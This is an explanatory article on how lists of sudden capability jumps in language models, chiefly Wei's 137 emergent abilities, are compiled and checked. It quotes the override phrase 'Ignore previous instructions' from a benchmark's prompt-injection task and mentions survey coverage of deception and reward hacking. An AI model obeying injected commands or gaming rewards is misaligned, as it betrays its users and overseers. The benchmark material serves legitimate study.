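# Lists of sudden capability jumps in language models: how they are compiled, checked and used as evidence

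## What a capability jump is and how it is plotted

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict what text comes next by training on a very large body of text. Developers build these models in different sizes, and the bigger ones generally predict better. On some tasks, though, the small models in a series do no better than guessing while a larger one does well. Since 2020 researchers have collected such cases in tables, appendices and blog posts. The best-known list is Jason Wei's, published in 2022, which has 137 "emergent abilities". Each entry on a list pairs a task, or a technique for getting a model to do a task, with the model in which someone first saw it work. People cite the lists when they argue about whether anyone can predict what the next model will be able to do.

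A capability jump, or jump for short, is a rise in performance from about chance level to well above it between neighbouring model sizes. The term does not imply any particular cause.

### The terms in an entry

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists three-digit addition and subtraction as an ability that emerged in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² training FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This is a typical entry.

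OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3 in 2020. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. The Georgetown research centre CSET explains that they start out random and that training adjusts them until the model turns inputs into the desired outputs more often. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, each trained on 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Models like these eight, built the same way at different sizes, form a model family.

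Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan, Katz and colleagues, 2020) uses a common approximation, C = 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, this gives 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 2.3 × 10²², the figure in the entry. "Scale" is the general term for the size of a training effort, whether measured in parameters, data or compute.

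Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples into the model's input without changing its parameters. In an addition example from *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), the input is "15 + 85 = 100", then "65 + 12 = 77", then "43 + 90 =", and the model should continue with 133. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the largest GPT-3 scored 34.2% on three-digit addition without examples and 80.4% with them, so an entry is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers prompted the model.

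Chance level is the score expected from guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it is 25%. On three-digit addition it is practically zero, because the sum can be anything from 200 to 1,998. A score of 30% is therefore barely above chance on MMLU, but on three-digit addition it shows that the model has learned a fair amount about adding. Some entries are techniques, such as having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. For these, the baseline is the score without the technique, and Wei and colleagues count the technique as emergent if it brings no benefit until the model is large enough.

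Exact match is a scoring rule that gives credit only for a wholly correct answer. If the answer is 133, then 132 scores zero, just as an unrelated word would. Cross-entropy loss is less strict. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, −ln p, averaged over tokens, and lower is better. Suppose the answer is a single token, and one model gives 133 a probability of 1% while a larger one gives it 20%, but both rate some wrong number as more likely. If each model outputs its most likely answer, both score zero on exact match, but the loss is 4.6 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

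### Drawing the curve

A scaling curve has one point for each model, with scale on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. Compute varies so much across a model family that the horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, which means that equal distances represent equal multiplications. The stretch from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOPs is as wide as the one from 10²² to 10²³. On a linear axis, seven of the eight GPT-3 models would fall in the leftmost 8% of the plot. The compute figures below come from Wei and colleagues, and the last column is calculated by division.

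| GPT-3 version (parameters) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of the previous version's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | – |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 2.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 1.7 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 2.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 2.5 |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 1.9 |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 13.6 |

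The last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, is by far the largest. It takes up more than a third of the width even on a logarithmic axis, and no model falls within it. When a score is low at 13 billion and high at 175 billion, the line between the two points is a guess, because the score could rise suddenly or gradually between them.

The curve is smooth when the vertical axis shows loss. Over a wide range, loss L follows a power law in compute C, L = aC⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage (for example, about 11% if b is 0.05). The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Brown and colleagues plotted the GPT-3 family together with six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and found that the trend known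 from earlier work continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with at most a slight departure.

Arithmetic scores, by contrast, rose suddenly. Wei and colleagues plot results on a test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 language tasks, that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stays close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rises sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, which corresponds to the 13-billion-parameter model. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the rise comes at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. However, Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA's loss on this test was already improving at sizes where nearly every answer was wrong. The later claim that scoring rules explain the jumps draws on this observation.

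It is unclear whether the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 comes before or after the jump. The entry records it as the first model that could do the task. But *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes the original GPT-3 result on multi-digit addition as flat, at approximately random performance, from 100 million parameters to 13 billion, with the jump after that. The two accounts concern slightly different tests, and both would fit a curve that rises slightly at 13 billion parameters and sharply at 175 billion. Either way, the 80.4% belongs to the largest model, whose accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. With few-shot prompting, it scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.4% on three digits, 25.5% on four and 9.3% on five.

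Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters can also learn to add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues had already written that the scale at which an ability appears can change with factors such as the quality of the training data, and that they were not claiming that any specific scale is required.

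### Where the definition comes from

The word "emergent" came to these lists from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that being able to reduce a large system to simple laws does not mean being able to predict its behaviour from them. The behaviour of large aggregates, he wrote, cannot be understood as "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". He rejected the idea that whoever knows the laws of elementary particles knows, in principle, everything worth knowing.

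Anderson's main example was symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so neither orientation prevails over time. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flipping at a measurable rate, and it makes no sense to expect a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms to flip at all. The sugar has a lasting handedness that the underlying laws do not favour. This makes it different in kind from ammonia, but the change does not occur with the addition of any particular atom. Anderson did write of sharp "phase transitions", and of a crystal that displays its new symmetry "suddenly and unpredictably". But on his account, transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems, which real systems only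 approach.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, brought the idea to AI. His *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) replied to a paper by Bommasani and colleagues that had named emergence as a main theme of foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. A few months later, in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt credited Anderson and gave the version of the idea that Wei and colleagues adapted. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that arises from an increase in scale and "phase transitions" only for sharp changes, a distinction that later writers often dropped.

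Steinhardt's four examples from AI history do not all look sharp. One was the rise of machine learning itself, which took most of two decades. He tied it to the falling price of storage (a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars). Another was few-shot translation, where GPT-3's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. Later in the same post he called all four "phase transitions", which was inconsistent with his own use of the term. In a follow-up, *Appendix: More Is Different in Other Domains*, he acknowledged that four cases might be cherry-picked and relied instead on how common emergence is in other sciences, especially biology.

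Wei and colleagues then defined an ability as emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and most later work repeats this definition. On a scaling curve, they wrote, performance stays near random up to some critical threshold of scale and then rises substantially above random. They called this pattern a phase transition, which merged the wide term with the narrow one.

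### Sharp, and impossible to extrapolate

CSET points out that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although readers generally take both to be central to the paper. In its example, professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, which fits the definition, but they gained those abilities through years of small improvements. Wei and colleagues clearly meant to exclude such cases, because their appendix lists tasks that improve smoothly with scale separately from emergent ones.

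Calling a jump sharp is a claim about the shape of a curve. Researchers can test it by training models at the sizes in between, or by scoring the same answers in another way. A jump is unpredictable if a forecaster could not have known about it before the large model existed, which depends on the forecaster's methods as much as on the model. A sharp change can be predictable, as the freezing of water is to anyone with a thermometer. An ability can also grow gradually through a whole model family and still surprise everyone because nobody thought to test for it. Wei and colleagues made a similar point when they noted that few-shot tasks are not explicitly part of training, so the full range of what a model can do is probably unknown.

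*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) argues that because an emergent ability is absent in small models, it cannot be predicted "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". This is true in a narrow sense, since extending a flat line at chance level only forecasts chance level. A forecast based on the loss, or on a score that gives partial credit, might still succeed. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) restates the argument as a claim that predicting the abilities of scaled-up models "will be impossible". This is much stronger than the original paper's claim, which came with the hope that a better understanding of emergence would make such predictions possible.

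Retellings have tended to add sharpness or unpredictability to the original definition, which mentions neither. Wei and Tay's own summary says that performance "unpredictably surges". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with the idea that capabilities "appear suddenly" past a threshold, but notes that Schaeffer and colleagues contest the suddenness. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), replaced model size with pre-training loss. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Their definition doesn't mention sharpness or unpredictability either.

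### The other meaning of "emergence"

"Emergence" has an older meaning in the study of complex systems that does not involve a scaling curve. It describes a whole that is hard to work out from its parts, and CSET gives ant colonies and market prices as examples. Programmers specify only a neural network's simple structure and its training procedure, so all of the network's abilities are emergent in this broad sense, and the label does not distinguish some abilities from others.

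In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue for a stricter definition of emergence, in which a few higher-level variables can replace a detailed account of a system's many parts and still predict what the system will do. For example, an engineer who knows the temperature and pressure of a gas can ignore its individual molecules. They complain that AI researchers mostly mean something else by the term, citing a survey of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously as models or datasets grow.

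On the stricter meaning, the steepness of the curve for three-digit addition is not evidence for or against emergence. A researcher would have to look inside the model for something like a procedure for adding and carrying, compact enough to predict the model's answers without reference to billions of parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* reports pathways inside several models that handle particular digit positions. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, had not learned general rules of addition.

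## The main lists and what they contain

### Forum threads and a bibliography

Researchers first collected jumps informally. In 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited research proposals on AI alignment, and Chris Olah wrote the section on studying how neural networks work internally. He wrote that "one often observes points where larger models discontinuously become better at a task", and gave arithmetic as his example. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether "often" was accurate. The only cases the reader knew of were addition, multiplication and symbolic substitution in GPT-3.

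A commenter who kept a bibliography on scaling laws replied with four more examples: changing the style of a text, learning new tasks from instructions, summarising after reinforcement learning, and criticising one's own answers to maths word problems. The commenter thought translation without examples, programming and dialogue might also belong, but would need to double-check them. Each ability was supposed to "kick in" somewhere between models of about a billion parameters and models ten to a thousand times larger. The reader had hoped for graphs with parameters on the horizontal axis, and the commenter suggested looking for them in the papers.

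The thread also discussed what should count as a jump. Someone pointed to fast progress during the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing program, and cited a November 2021 paper, so this part of the thread dates from then or later. The reply was that progress within one training run might not be the same kind of thing as a difference between finished models. A spike during training can have a trivial cause, such as a drop in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The later lists of jumps mostly compare finished models.

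In another forum discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a commenter imagined questioning a forecaster who can extrapolate the trend in how well models predict text, but has no idea at what size few-shot learning will appear or which ability will come next. One question is about "spikes in capabilities", which suggests that forum readers already had such cases in mind.

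The pseudonymous writer Gwern keeps a longer and tidier collection, an annotated bibliography of 32 works on emergence, ordered from newest to oldest. The newest is from 2024, and 12 are from 2022. Three are studies of human cognition and its development, from 1991, 2009 and 2010. Each item is a whole paper, so the number of items is not a count of jumps. The GPT-3 and BIG-Bench papers each report many jumps, while other items are theories of why jumps happen. The bibliography omits the critique by Schaeffer and colleagues, who dispute that the jumps are sudden. The page also links to a Reddit thread that collected examples of capability spikes.

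### The table in the 2022 paper

Wei and colleagues worked from a written definition and took their cases from published results. Their summary table has 23 rows, of which 10 are few-shot prompting tasks and 13 are techniques. The tasks include arithmetic, spotting toxic comments, and Word in Context, a test of word meaning.

The rows range in compute from 8.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a factor of about 28,000. The highest figure is for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on Word in Context. The lowest is for a LaMDA model trained to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition. It is listed with 40 million parameters, but the paper's own list of models has no LaMDA of that size, and the one with this compute has 57 million. An ability can therefore be on the list without requiring a model that was large even by 2022 standards.

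A row can go out of date when a smaller model is found to have the same ability. The row for instruction following lists FLAN, a 68-billion-parameter version of LaMDA that Google had trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues mention that another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, but they left the figure in the row at 68 billion.

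One of the ten task rows just reads "Many BIG-Bench tasks" and refers the reader to an appendix, which is where most of the material is. Two of the co-authors had sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Counting up their categories gives:

- 67 emergent tasks, of which 25 first worked in GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 in PaLM
- 58 tasks that improved smoothly with scale
- 45 tasks on which no model beat chance
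- 40 tasks that fitted none of these

In the last group, performance on 27 tasks was above chance but did not correlate with scale. Performance on another five got worse as models grew, and six had too few examples or incomplete results. The remaining two are unusual cases. The appendix describes one of them, "arithmetic", as emergent at 1 billion parameters, "which is none of the above categories", so the list of 67 omits a task that Wei and colleagues considered emergent.

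The survey deliberately covers only pre-trained Transformer language models, although it notes that emergence in language processing might go back to 2004 or earlier. It also treats separately a group of influential results in which a general-purpose model beat the best specialised system on a benchmark, as GPT-3 did on two question-answering tests and PaLM did on three tests of arithmetic reasoning. The scaling curves for these results were smooth, so they were not necessarily emergent abilities.

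### Where the 137 come from

Wei, then a researcher at Google Brain, published the post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* on his own website to address whether emergence was rare. The list contains 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, 7 tasks from individual papers, and 12 techniques.

Nearly all of this was already in the paper. The 67 BIG-Bench tasks are the ones in the appendix, now sorted by model. The 12 techniques are the table's 13, with two rows on chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning before the answer) merged into one. Six of the seven tasks from individual papers are also in the table. Only the seventh, in which GPT-3 learns from a few examples to clean up garbled words, is missing from the paper's lists. The remaining 51 entries come from splitting up MMLU. Someone who cites both the paper and the list of 137 is therefore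 mostly citing the same evidence twice.

Wei calls the 12 techniques "prompting strategies", but some, such as instruction following and the LaMDA addition method, involve finetuning or training by his own description. Others are ways of prompting. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times with different chains of reasoning, and the majority answer is chosen. Zero-shot chain-of-thought adds the sentence "Let's think step-by-step" to a maths problem.

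The table below sorts all 137 abilities by the model in which Wei says each first appeared. Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind model families. Wei in one place calls the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model "PaLM 64B", which the table corrects to 62B.

| Model | BIG-Bench | MMLU | Single papers | Techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B | 2 | – | 2 | – | 4 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15 | – | 2 | 2 | 19 |
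| LaMDA 137B | 8 | – | – | – | 8 |
| Gopher 7B | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gopher 280B | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chinchilla 7B | – | 7 | – | – | 7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | – | 44 | – | – | 44 |
| PaLM 8B | 3 | – | – | – | 3 |
| PaLM 62B | 14 | – | – | 1 | 15 |
| PaLM 540B | 25 | – | 1 | – | 26 |
| Six others | – | – | – | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **67** | **51** | **7** | **12** | **137** |

The largest GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM models account for 99 of the 137 entries, or 72%. Chinchilla 70B accounts for 44 of the 51 MMLU subjects, and PaLM 540B for 25 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks. In these cases, only the last point on the family's curve is above chance, and there is no larger model in the family to confirm the jump. For Chinchilla, the next-largest model on the curve is a tenth of the size.

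GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B, which are also on the list, perform near chance on all 14 tasks grouped under PaLM 62B, although both have more parameters than PaLM 62B and used more training compute. 62 billion parameters is therefore not a general threshold above which models can solve a GRE reading question or guess a film from emoji.

Wei asked readers to email him any abilities he had missed, so he did not claim that the list was complete. But The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, written before GPT-4 came out, reported that he had counted "all the emergent abilities discovered so far". It also argued that the number mattered, because individual cases could be dismissed as curiosities, but an accumulation of them pointed to a possible qualitative leap past a certain scale. The list still has exactly the 137 entries given in its title, and none of them comes from a model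 later than PaLM.

### How the count depends on the unit

If the number of entries is used as evidence, it matters what counts as one entry. In the 2022 paper, the multiple-choice exam MMLU takes up three rows. One counts the whole exam as a single ability, using GPT-3's average over all 57 subjects, while the other two cover 26 subjects for Gopher and 30 for Chinchilla. The blog has 51 entries for the same exam, all for Chinchilla.

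Neither way of counting is wrong. Counting by subject can reveal an early rise that an average hides. Wei and colleagues grouped the subjects into four broad areas and found the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla at around chance in each, but the blog lists seven individual subjects as emerging with that model, including high-school psychology and professional medicine. Still, the 51 subjects are hardly independent discoveries, since they share a format, a scoring rule and a set of models. Anything in that set-up that produces a spurious jump in one subject will probably do so in many.

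Counting MMLU as one entry reduces the list from 137 entries to 87, and also counting BIG-Bench as one reduces it to 21. The second reduction goes too far, because BIG-Bench's tasks came from many contributors and range from cryptic crosswords to debugging code. Still, 118 of the 137 entries (86%) come from these two test collections, so a problem with either would affect a large part of the list.

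Some entries overlap, both across collections and within them. The GPT-3 13B entry for three-digit addition and subtraction overlaps with "modified arithmetic", a BIG-Bench entry for the same model. Logical fallacies appear both in BIG-Bench, as "logical fallacy detection" at PaLM 540B, and in MMLU, as "Logical Fallacies" at Chinchilla 70B. The BIG-Bench entries include three tasks about metaphors and three about proverbs. The techniques include chain-of-thought prompting in its ordinary, zero-shot and multilingual forms, and self-consistency, which builds on it.

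A count of successes is also hard to interpret without the number of candidates. That number is known for the two collections, where the successes are 67 of 210 BIG-Bench tasks (32%) and 51 of 57 MMLU subjects (89%). There is no such number for the seven single tasks or the 12 techniques. Wei describes the techniques as those he had "seen so far in the literature", and there would be no reason to list a technique that helps models of every size. The post therefore supports an answer to its opening question for BIG-Bench (about a third of tasks, in the judgement of two people), but not for language tasks in general.

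### A contest for tasks that get worse

Performance on five BIG-Bench tasks got worse with scale, and the 2022 paper put these tasks in a leftover category. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks, with a prize pool of $250,000. Anyone could enter a set of questions on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The contest is this field's clearest example of a collection with published entry rules. It didn't produce a list of jumps, but it ran into a problem that also applies to such lists.

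An entry needed at least 300 examples, and the organisers recommended about 1,000. Contestants had to explain why the task mattered and include scaling curves for GPT-3. The organisers then ran the task on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the contestants had no access to, to catch tasks that exploited some quirk of GPT-3, by accident or design. They also paid people to answer a random sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task, because wrong labels can easily produce inverse scaling. A set of true-or-false questions with the labels switched, for example, would almost certainly show it. The human answers agreed with the contestants' labels at least 98% of the time.

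Wei's list had none of these safeguards. The check on labels was less necessary because most of the tasks came from established benchmarks. A test on held-out model families would have been more useful, since most entries name a single model and don't show whether a different family would make the same jump.

The contest drew 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second, some of which may have been improved versions of first-round entries. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

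The winning tasks are easy for people. Memo Trap asks the model to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to finish with "fonder". Redefine sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit, which is then 4. NeQA inserts a "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. Small models guess, while larger ones understand the original question well enough to answer it but ignore the "not". Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was a good decision, after ten examples in which good bets happened to win and bad bets happened to lose. Larger models pick up that pattern and start to call a bad bet a good decision if it won.

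McKenzie and colleagues sort the 11 tasks by likely cause. In four, memorised text or habits from training override the instructions. In another four, the task contains an easier one that the model does instead. Two have misleading examples in the prompt. In the remaining task, a test of logical inference, the model seems to copy a mistake people often make.

The Inverse Scaling Prize had tested models of up to 280 billion parameters and about 560 zettaFLOPs (5.6 × 10²³ FLOPs) of training compute. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ran the contest's 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and 4.5 times that compute. Performance still fell steadily with scale on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, forming a U shape, and on one it rose throughout. The paper's tentative explanation is that an easier task is hidden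 inside the real one, and that small models can do neither, medium ones do the easier task, and large ones can ignore it.

The count of seven reversals out of 11 overstates the recovery. Wei, Kim and colleagues warn that a U-shape does not mean a model has solved the task. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest. PaLM recovered strongly on the other two, Hindsight Neglect and a task about rounding to significant figures. The seventh is the algebra task, on which PaLM never declined.

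The later results for GPT-4 are mixed too. It reached 100% accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It also did well on Into the Unknown, where results had still been getting worse with PaLM. But on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. On the contest's prompt-injection task, the model must repeat or capitalise a sentence even when it contains a command, such as "Ignore previous instructions". Models got better at this up to about 10²¹ FLOPs and then got worse, apparently because they became better at following the injected command. Someone who tested only small models would have listed this as a task that improves with scale.

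It is not safe to assume that a curve will keep its direction beyond the tested range. Most of Wei's 137 entries record a rise in score at the largest model tested, but they don't show whether the score kept rising, levelled off or fell in larger models.

TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, is classified differently from list to list. Wei lists it as an emergent ability of Gopher 280B, which scored more than 20% above chance on a multiple-choice version while smaller Gopher models were at chance. McKenzie and colleagues cite it as inverse scaling because larger models were less truthful in the original experiments. The appendix of the 2022 paper lists the BIG-Bench version among tasks on which performance does not correlate with scale, while Wei, Kim and colleagues call that version U-shaped. These last two descriptions are compatible, because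 a curve that falls and then rises may show little correlation overall. The others differ because the models and the question format differed. An entry that gives only the name "TruthfulQA" therefore omits information needed to classify it.

### A survey built from a search

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, used a third method, a literature search. They say that for their main section they selected all the papers that Google Scholar returned for the query "Emergent Abilities" "Large Language model". Elsewhere, however, they say they combined keyword search with following citations from the founding papers, and favoured studies that explain or predict jumps over studies that only report a new one.

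These two accounts aren't quite consistent, and the difference affects what a reader can infer. A complete set of search results would be some guide to what researchers have published, though Google Scholar's results change over time and would miss a paper that reports a jump without using the word "emergent". A selection that favours explanations is more useful for understanding the dispute, but it can't show how common jumps are.

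The survey's scope is much wider than Wei's. It covers AI agents built on language models and large reasoning models, which developers train further with reinforcement learning and which search through possible solutions before answering. It also covers harmful behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. It mostly leaves out images and video. Reasoning models broaden the notion of scale, because some of their gains come from extra training after the main run or from more computation per answer, and the horizontal axis of Wei's curves doesn't measure either.

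Berti and colleagues' survey is the most up-to-date of these collections, and its current version discusses papers from 2026, but it adds no tasks to the count. They do not list every reported task again and instead refer readers to the 137, which they mistakenly place in the appendix of the 2022 paper. The appendix has only the 67 BIG-Bench tasks, and the full list is only on Wei's blog. A reader who follows the reference finds less than half of the list and misses the MMLU entries, which make up more than a third of it.

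Berti and colleagues also set a stricter standard than Wei for a convincing entry. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they require a compact mechanism inside the model and ask whether interfering with it changes the behaviour. Researchers have begun to supply such evidence for a handful of abilities, but Berti and colleagues write that most of the 137 remain untested against this standard.

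## Choosing the models and the measure of scale

Anyone who compiles or checks a list of jumps has to decide which models to compare and which measure of scale to put on the horizontal axis. Large models are expensive to train, so developers train only a few sizes, which limits the choice of models.

### The gap below the largest model

Wei and colleagues give the parameter counts, training tokens and training compute of 36 models in six families. The table shows the training compute of each family's largest model divided by that of the next-largest.

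| Family | Next-largest model | Largest model | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion parameters, 8.47 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 70 billion, 5.63 × 10²³ | 66 |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.28 × 10²² | 280 billion, 5.46 × 10²³ | 43 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion, 2.31 × 10²² | 175 billion, 3.14 × 10²³ | 14 |
| PaLM | 62 billion, 2.90 × 10²³ | 540 billion, 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 9 |
| LaMDA | 69 billion, 1.20 × 10²³ | 137 billion, 5.54 × 10²³ | 5 |
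| Anthropic | 12 billion, 6.12 × 10²² | 52 billion, 2.65 × 10²³ (corrected) | 4 |

In every family except LaMDA, this last step is the widest. It is also where most of Wei's 137 entries report a jump.

A wide gap in compute between models can make a steady rise in scores look sudden. Suppose the score on a four-option multiple-choice test stays at chance (25%) up to the 7.1-billion-parameter Chinchilla, then rises by 7 percentage points with every doubling of compute. The 70-billion-parameter model used 66 times as much compute, which is about six doublings, so it would score about 67%. In the sketch below, X marks the four Chinchilla models and o marks models that nobody trained.

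```
score
 67% |                                      X
 60% |                                  o
 53% |                              o
 46% |                          o
 39% |                      o
 32% |                  o
 25% |X      X      X
     +----------------------------------------
      417M   1.4B   7.1B                   70B
          model (spaced by log of compute)
```

The X's alone show three models at chance and one far above it. This counts as a jump because two sizes are neighbours if nobody has trained a model of a size between them. But the four X's would look the same whether the score rose gradually across the gap or leapt from 25% to 67% at one point within it.

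The same trend would look less dramatic in other families. At 7 points per doubling, scores would rise by about 26 points over GPT-3's last step, 22 over PaLM's and 15 over LaMDA's. Chinchilla would seem to have the most abrupt ability of the four even if all of them improved at the same rate.

This matters for Wei's list because nearly a third of its entries are MMLU subjects credited to Chinchilla 70B, and these depend on the widest gap in the table. The compute figure in such an entry is also only an upper limit. Wei and colleagues' summary table gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs for Chinchilla on MMLU, roughly the compute of the first model that passed, but the ability could have appeared anywhere above 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

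Some comparisons are valid even when the models are far apart in scale. Wei and colleagues found that between the two largest models, scores rose the most in the humanities and social sciences and the least in science and mathematics. All the subjects are compared over the same interval, so the ranking holds however scores changed within it.

Which abilities make the list also depends on how far up in scale the chosen models go. On Word in Context, the test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing when given a single example. GPT-3's developers thought the cause might be the model's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a different kind of model. PaLM 540B later scored above chance without such a redesign. A compiler who had stopped at Chinchilla would have classed the task as one that models don't learn through scale.

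Borrowing points from another model family is a cheaper way to fill a gap than training new models. For example, PaLM 8B, at 3.74 × 10²² FLOPs, and PaLM 62B, at 2.90 × 10²³, both fall inside Chinchilla's gap. But PaLM was trained on different data, and PaLM 62B outperforms larger models from other families on some tasks, so a borrowed point may lie far from Chinchilla's own curve.

Researchers can also test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested checkpoints from six sizes of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Checkpoints of the largest model supply many data points between the finished 30-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models. They are imperfect substitutes for finished models, because a large model stopped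 early can differ in quality from a small one trained to the end with the same compute.

### Checking a listed compute figure

Compute figures in published tables contain errors, and checking them against the approximation C = 6ND catches some of them. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making the prediction, and about four are for calculating how to adjust the parameters.

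Anthropic trained its largest model in the table, which has 52 billion parameters, on 850 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (52 × 10⁹) × (850 × 10⁹), or about 2.65 × 10²³ FLOPs. Wei and colleagues' table of models lists 2.65 × 10²², a tenth of that. This is a misprint, since their summary table of abilities lists 2.6 × 10²³ for the same model, which agrees with the rule. The lower figure would also give the 52-billion-parameter model less than half the compute of the 12-billion-parameter one, even though Anthropic trained all four of its models in the table on the same number of tokens.

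An error like this can change a curve. The entry that depends on this model concerns calibration, or how well a model can tell which of its answers are right. One method of measuring calibration became better than the other only at 52 billion parameters. If that result were plotted at the misprinted figure, it would sit to the left of the 12-billion-parameter model, and the ability would seem to vanish as compute grew.

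The rule holds to within 3% for the other 35 models. The check also confirms that the parameter count and the compute in the entry for eight-digit addition are inconsistent. Training a model with 40 million parameters on 262 billion tokens would take 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, not the listed 8.9 × 10¹⁹.

However, agreement with the rule is weak evidence that a figure is correct. The close match suggests that someone may have calculated the compute column from the other two. If so, a wrong token count would produce a wrong compute figure that still agrees with the rule. Chinchilla 7.1B may be an example. The table lists 199 billion training tokens for it, marked "sic", and 314 billion for both smaller Chinchilla models. If the true count were also 314 billion, the model's compute would be 1.34 × 10²² FLOPs and the gap above it would shrink from 66-fold to 42-fold.

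The rule needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should be the number of parameters used per token, because the total would overstate the compute, sometimes many times over.

### Parameters, compute, loss or date

The number of parameters is the simplest measure of scale, but it leaves out the training data. Chinchilla 70B has a quarter of the parameters of Gopher 280B but used 3% more compute, because DeepMind trained it on four times as many tokens. Going from Chinchilla 7.1B to 70B multiplies the parameters by ten and the compute by 66.

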